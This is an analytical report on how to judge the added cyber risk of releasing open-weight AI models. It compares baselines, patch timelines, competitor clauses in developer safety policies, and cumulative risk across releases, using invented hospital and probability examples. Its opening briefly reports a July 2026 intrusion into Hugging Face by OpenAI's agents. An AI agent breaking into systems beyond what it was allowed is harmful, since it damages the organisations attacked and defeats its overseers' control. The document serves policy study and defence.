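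There is less evidence from live incidents. Hugging Face reportedly used open-weight models in its response to the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents. That would show the models were useful enough to deploy in an emergency, but not that they worked better than the alternatives. Z.AI's search with GLM-5.3 found 2,436 verified flaws, which is stronger evidence that open-weight models can help defenders, although finding flaws is no longer the slowest step.

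Marginal-risk assessments should count the benefit defenders gain beyond what they get from the closed models they can already use. Microsoft and Google gain little from GLM-5.3 when they also have access to Mythos Preview. A small software maker that has confidential code and is not part of Glasswing may gain a lot, provided it has engineers who can run the model and act on its findings.

### What a head start is worth

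Anthropic argues that early access through Glasswing gives defenders an advantage while similar models are still scarce. Mozilla's repair of 271 flaws in Firefox supports this view. Those flaws are gone from the current version however capable the next open-weight model is, so even a short head start can have a lasting benefit.

The opposing argument is that a head start of a few months is too short to matter. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came close to it in exploit development. Almost seven months after the announcement, 4,458 reported open-source flaws still had no known patch, and more than 30,000 other candidates still awaited review by the outside firms. Attackers who search the same projects with an open-weight model may find some of these flaws.

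How many flaws defenders find depends on how often separate searches turn up the same flaw. VulnCheck describes a case in which the security company AISLE discovered a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Part of the increase could come from a change in how Anthropic labels its findings, but the company also reports that rediscovery is becoming more common.

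As a result, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the period before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others, starting with flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. The 90-day period was based on the assumption that a flaw would probably stay private for months, which Anthropic no longer believes. A shorter deadline gives software makers a reason to hurry, but if a volunteer cannot finish a patch in 30 days, Anthropic will publish the flaw before it is fixed.

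The two views of the head start fit different kinds of software. Four months is long enough for a browser maker with paid engineers and automatic updates to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix to most users, but it is often too short to do the same for a library that other companies build into their devices. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed, which is where the delays now are.

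Publishing a patch can increase the danger for people who do not install it. Ament and colleagues showed with Firefox that an open-weight model can turn a published fix into an exploit. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of finding the image viewer's flaw within a year if nobody reports it, but a 50% chance of working it out once the maker publishes a patch. A hospital that installs the patch the same day removes the risk, but one that leaves it uninstalled for the year faces a 50% risk instead of 10%. As open-weight models improve, attackers will become more likely to find the flaw without a patch, which strengthens the case for publishing one quickly.

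### Systems that update slowly or not at all

Faster discovery also creates more work for the people who install patches. By May, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected the number of its own patches to keep growing for some time. If a hospital's staff can test and install 20 patches a month and suppliers start sending 60, the hospital falls another 40 behind each month.

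Some equipment cannot take updates quickly, however many staff are available. A power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and a change to a medical scanner may need new safety checks. Anthropic exempts such software, including critical infrastructure, from its 30-day deadline and will agree a timetable with the maker. This keeps the details private for longer, but an attacker with a capable model could still find the flaw independently.

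These organisations benefit more from protections that do not depend on any single patch. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, a second login step and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. A hospital can also put its scanners on a separate network, so a malicious image sent by email never reaches them.

Defenders gain least when a system is no longer supported. If a scanner's manufacturer has gone out of business, a hospital could use an open-weight model to look for flaws in the scanner's software, but it usually cannot fix them because it has neither the source code nor the right to change it. It can then only isolate or replace the scanner. An attacker can exploit flaws found by the same model without the source code or the right to change it.

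## Which baseline to measure against

An estimate of what attackers or defenders gain from a release depends on what they already had. Kapoor and colleagues let the assessor choose the baseline, while NTIA required a risk to pass all three of its comparisons. Developers have since used several other baselines, and the same test results can lead to opposite conclusions depending on which one is used.

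Suppose a developer publishes a model that hacks as well as a closed model released six months earlier, which is within the lag that AISI measured. In a new version of the hospital example, 100 of the 1,000 intrusions attempted each year succeed after the release, even though some hospitals use the model for defence. A regulator allows any release that adds no more than 20 successful intrusions. All the figures are invented:

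| Baseline | Successful intrusions under the baseline | Added by the release | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 50 | 50 | Too risky |
| Closed models with safeguards, no open-weight models | 70 | 30 | Too risky |
| All existing models, including older open-weight ones | 90 | 10 | Acceptable |
| All existing models, including a competitor's equally capable open-weight model | 100 | 0 | Acceptable |
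| The newest closed models without safeguards | 110 | −10 | Acceptable |

The last row compares raw test scores. Criminals cannot use those models, so the −10 does not mean anyone is safer.

The absolute risk is 100 intrusions in every row. If the regulator set a limit of 80, the release would fail. But if all existing models remain available and no competitor releases an equivalent, 90 intrusions would succeed even if the developer withheld the weights. Exceeding an absolute limit therefore doesn't mean that blocking the release would bring the risk below it.

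GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in exploit development about four months later, is a real example of this kind of release. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in autumn 2026 that even publishing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends more than it created a new kind of danger. His main evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A burst of critical vulnerability disclosures, called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. Neither the quiet month nor the disclosures show how many attacks would have happened without GLM-5.3, so they are not enough to fill in the table for it.

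### Before AI and after it

The 2025 paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

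A single company can use more than one baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of the baseline in a footnote on novel chemical and biological weapons. Elsewhere, the policy lets the company compare its risks with those that other developers' models already pose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists two other baselines in use, human performance and a company's own previous model.

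The paper on pre-AI and post-AI baselines is mainly concerned about a shift towards the second kind, because a post-AI baseline rises with every dangerous release. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a severe cyberattack. Ten developers publish models one after another, each model raises the chance by one percentage point, and the rules allow each release to add up to two points:

| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
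|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second | 7% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Third | 8% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Tenth | 15% | 1 point | 10 points |

All ten releases pass when each is measured against the models already available, even though together they triple the chance of a severe attack from 5% to 15%. If the baseline stays at the original 5%, the third release fails. A developer who released the tenth model first would have failed under either baseline, because that model would have added ten points at once. A baseline that moves with each release therefore limits how much risk a single release can add but not the total increase, and developers can satisfy it by releasing smaller improvements more often.

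A fixed baseline has a different fault. If an eleventh developer publishes a model with the same abilities as the tenth developer's, the chance of an attack stays at 15%. But measured against the original 5%, the new model still appears to add ten percentage points, so it is blocked.

The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Stating the baseline takes little effort and would make published assessments much easier to compare. Preparing to reduce the total risk is harder because no single developer controls it.

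*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for using marginal risk for cyberattacks because these attacks would happen without AI too. It adds that assessors should state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But it leaves the choice of baseline open, including whether to count models that competitors are expected to release soon.

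### The case for comparing with existing models

If the eleventh developer withholds its model, attackers will use one of the ten already available. Withholding it makes no hospital safer, and the public loses the new model's benefits. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages and giving researchers with little money something they can study. Tse and colleagues likewise consider the added risk minimal when an open-weight model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. This argument is the strongest defence of the post-AI baseline. It is hard to fault for a developer deciding about one model, because withholding that model can prevent only the harm its release would have caused.

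Comparing two models is also easier than estimating the yearly chance of a severe attack. A developer can run both models on the same exploit tests within days, but nobody can estimate that chance with much confidence.

European transport regulation offers a precedent. Its GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The parallel is imperfect because a new train often replaces an old one, while a new open-weight model adds to the earlier ones, which nobody can withdraw.

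The defence also requires that the new model gives attackers nothing new. Two models with the same exploit score can differ in ways that matter to an attacker, such as how much hardware they need or how well they respond to fine-tuning. And a model that gives attackers no new ability may also offer other users little that is new. The benefits then have to come from something else, such as a more permissive licence or better support for a particular language.

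Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, so an assessor who assumes they add none is guessing.

### When a competitor has already released

Some companies have written comparisons with competitors into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how these provisions work. Of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred to such comparisons explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

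Companies word the baseline differently. Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including current open-weight models. Amazon's threshold for offensive cyber operations concerns help beyond what public research or existing tools provide. Its example is internet search, which is close to a pre-AI baseline. Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this would exempt two equally dangerous models, because attackers without one could use the other.

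OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach, has one of the more detailed provisions. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

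These provisions make the full effect of an open-weight release harder to estimate. In the hospital example, the release added ten intrusions to those possible with existing models. If a company with a closed model then cites the new weights as a reason to loosen its filters, and five more intrusions succeed as a result, the release has led to 15. An assessor who looks only at what attackers can do with the published weights will miss the additional five.

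The argument in favour is similar to the one for the eleventh model. Safeguards cost money and take time, and they protect hardly anyone if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A company that keeps them may also lose customers to a competitor without them.

Williams and colleagues counter that a company must judge three things correctly: how capable the other model is, how good its safeguards are, and whether the total risk would stay the same. Companies often lack information about their competitors, and commercial pressure gives them a reason to judge in their own favour.

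The first two judgements are easier when the other model has open weights, because anyone can test it and an attacker can remove its safeguards. The third remains difficult, because the total stays the same only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. A criminal who already uses a closed chatbot may lack the servers and skill to run a very large open-weight model, so would benefit if the chatbot's filters became weaker. A more skilled attacker might use one model to find flaws and the other to build exploits.

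Even accurate judgements could lead to worse safeguards across the industry, because the least careful company would set the standard for the rest. OpenAI's promise to remain stricter than the other developer slows this process, but a company can keep such a promise by being only slightly stricter.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that relying on this clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that its marginal contribution to risk was small even when it was not. The current policy requires Anthropic to acknowledge significant absolute risks from its models even if its share of the risk is limited. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit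 Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

This improves matters by making the argument visible, but it does not limit the total. The rewrite also removed the policy's references to cyber operations, as Williams and Freund note, so the required reports do not have to cover hacking.

### Who answers for the total

In the ten-release example, each developer can truthfully say that it added one percentage point to the risk. Yet the public faces a 15% chance of a severe attack, and each developer is responsible for only a small part of it. This is the most serious objection to judging releases only against existing models, and it holds even if every assessment is accurate.

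Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who works in five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway from exposure at the other four. Some jurisdictions hold every owner liable regardless.

Blunter critics see marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. They compare an AI developer to a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argue that the existence of a second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first one's conduct acceptable.

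The comparison makes a persuasive ethical point, but it is not a good example of low marginal risk. Either laboratory could start a pandemic without the other, so together they create a monthly risk of about 2%, and closing one would cut it almost in half. An assessor who correctly subtracted the risk that would remain without each laboratory would find both unacceptable. The excuse works only if the assessor asks whether one laboratory is worse than the other instead of how much risk it adds.

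Attackers may need only one capable open-weight model, so each additional developer can add less risk than the one before. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of publishing a model that can break into a widely used program. The chance that attackers get such a model is 80% with one developer, 96% with two, and 99.2% with three. The third developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, far less than the third of the total risk that some critics assume each developer must contribute.

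But the same numbers make responsibility harder to assign. Each of the three can treat the other two as the baseline and conclude that it adds 3.2 points. These contributions total 9.6 points, but a joint decision to withhold would prevent all 99.2, so separate marginal assessments would leave 89.6 points unassigned.

Another reply is that developers go ahead because they believe their participation makes a good outcome more likely, for instance through safety research. That may be true, but it is a claim about benefits and needs its own evidence. Critics answer that they object to using marginal risk as an accepted standard, whatever a company's motives. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also warns that if companies count the releases they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

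### Attempts to combine the tests

Older industries set absolute limits on risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers more often set thresholds for what a model can do, partly because they cannot estimate the probability of harm as precisely.

Bengio and colleagues present marginal risk as one approach to open-weight releases and call it complex in practice, because a model's effect after release depends on the circumstances. They warn about accumulating risk and want developers to evaluate the risks before any open-weight release, with extra tests for what attackers could do by fine-tuning the model. They do not propose a limit on the total risk or say who should enforce one, consistent with their decision not to make specific policy recommendations.

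The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues goes further by giving the two tests different jobs. A comparison with the best closed models determines how thoroughly the developer should examine a release:

| Ability compared with the best closed models | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Higher | The most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring |
| About equal | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
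| Well below | Simplified tests and self-governance |

The decision to publish depends on a separate, absolute test. The developer can release a model in the green zone with ordinary precautions, restricts or stages the release of one in the yellow zone, and suspends the release of one in the red zone. The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a capable attacker could make it do, and how much harm society can absorb. The same weights could therefore be unacceptable while most hospitals lack an important patch and tolerable once they have installed it.

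This division avoids the worst result in the ten-release example, because the developer has to suspend the tenth model's release if it crosses a red line, even if it is only slightly more dangerous than the ninth. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

The first test still uses a moving baseline, which is the weak point. Suppose closed models improve quickly for a year after an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview. Another open-weight model with the same hacking ability would then be well below the best closed models and would qualify for simplified tests. The red line would not have moved, but a developer using simplified tests might not notice that the model had crossed it. A minimum level of testing for any model near a red line, however far closed models have advanced, would fix this.

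The framework also leaves the zone decision to the developer, who has a commercial interest in publishing and knows only part of what other companies are about to release. A regulator or another body with access to several developers' plans would be better placed to add up the risks. None of the ten developers has to decide whether to accept the full ten-point increase, but such a body could treat the ten releases as one decision.
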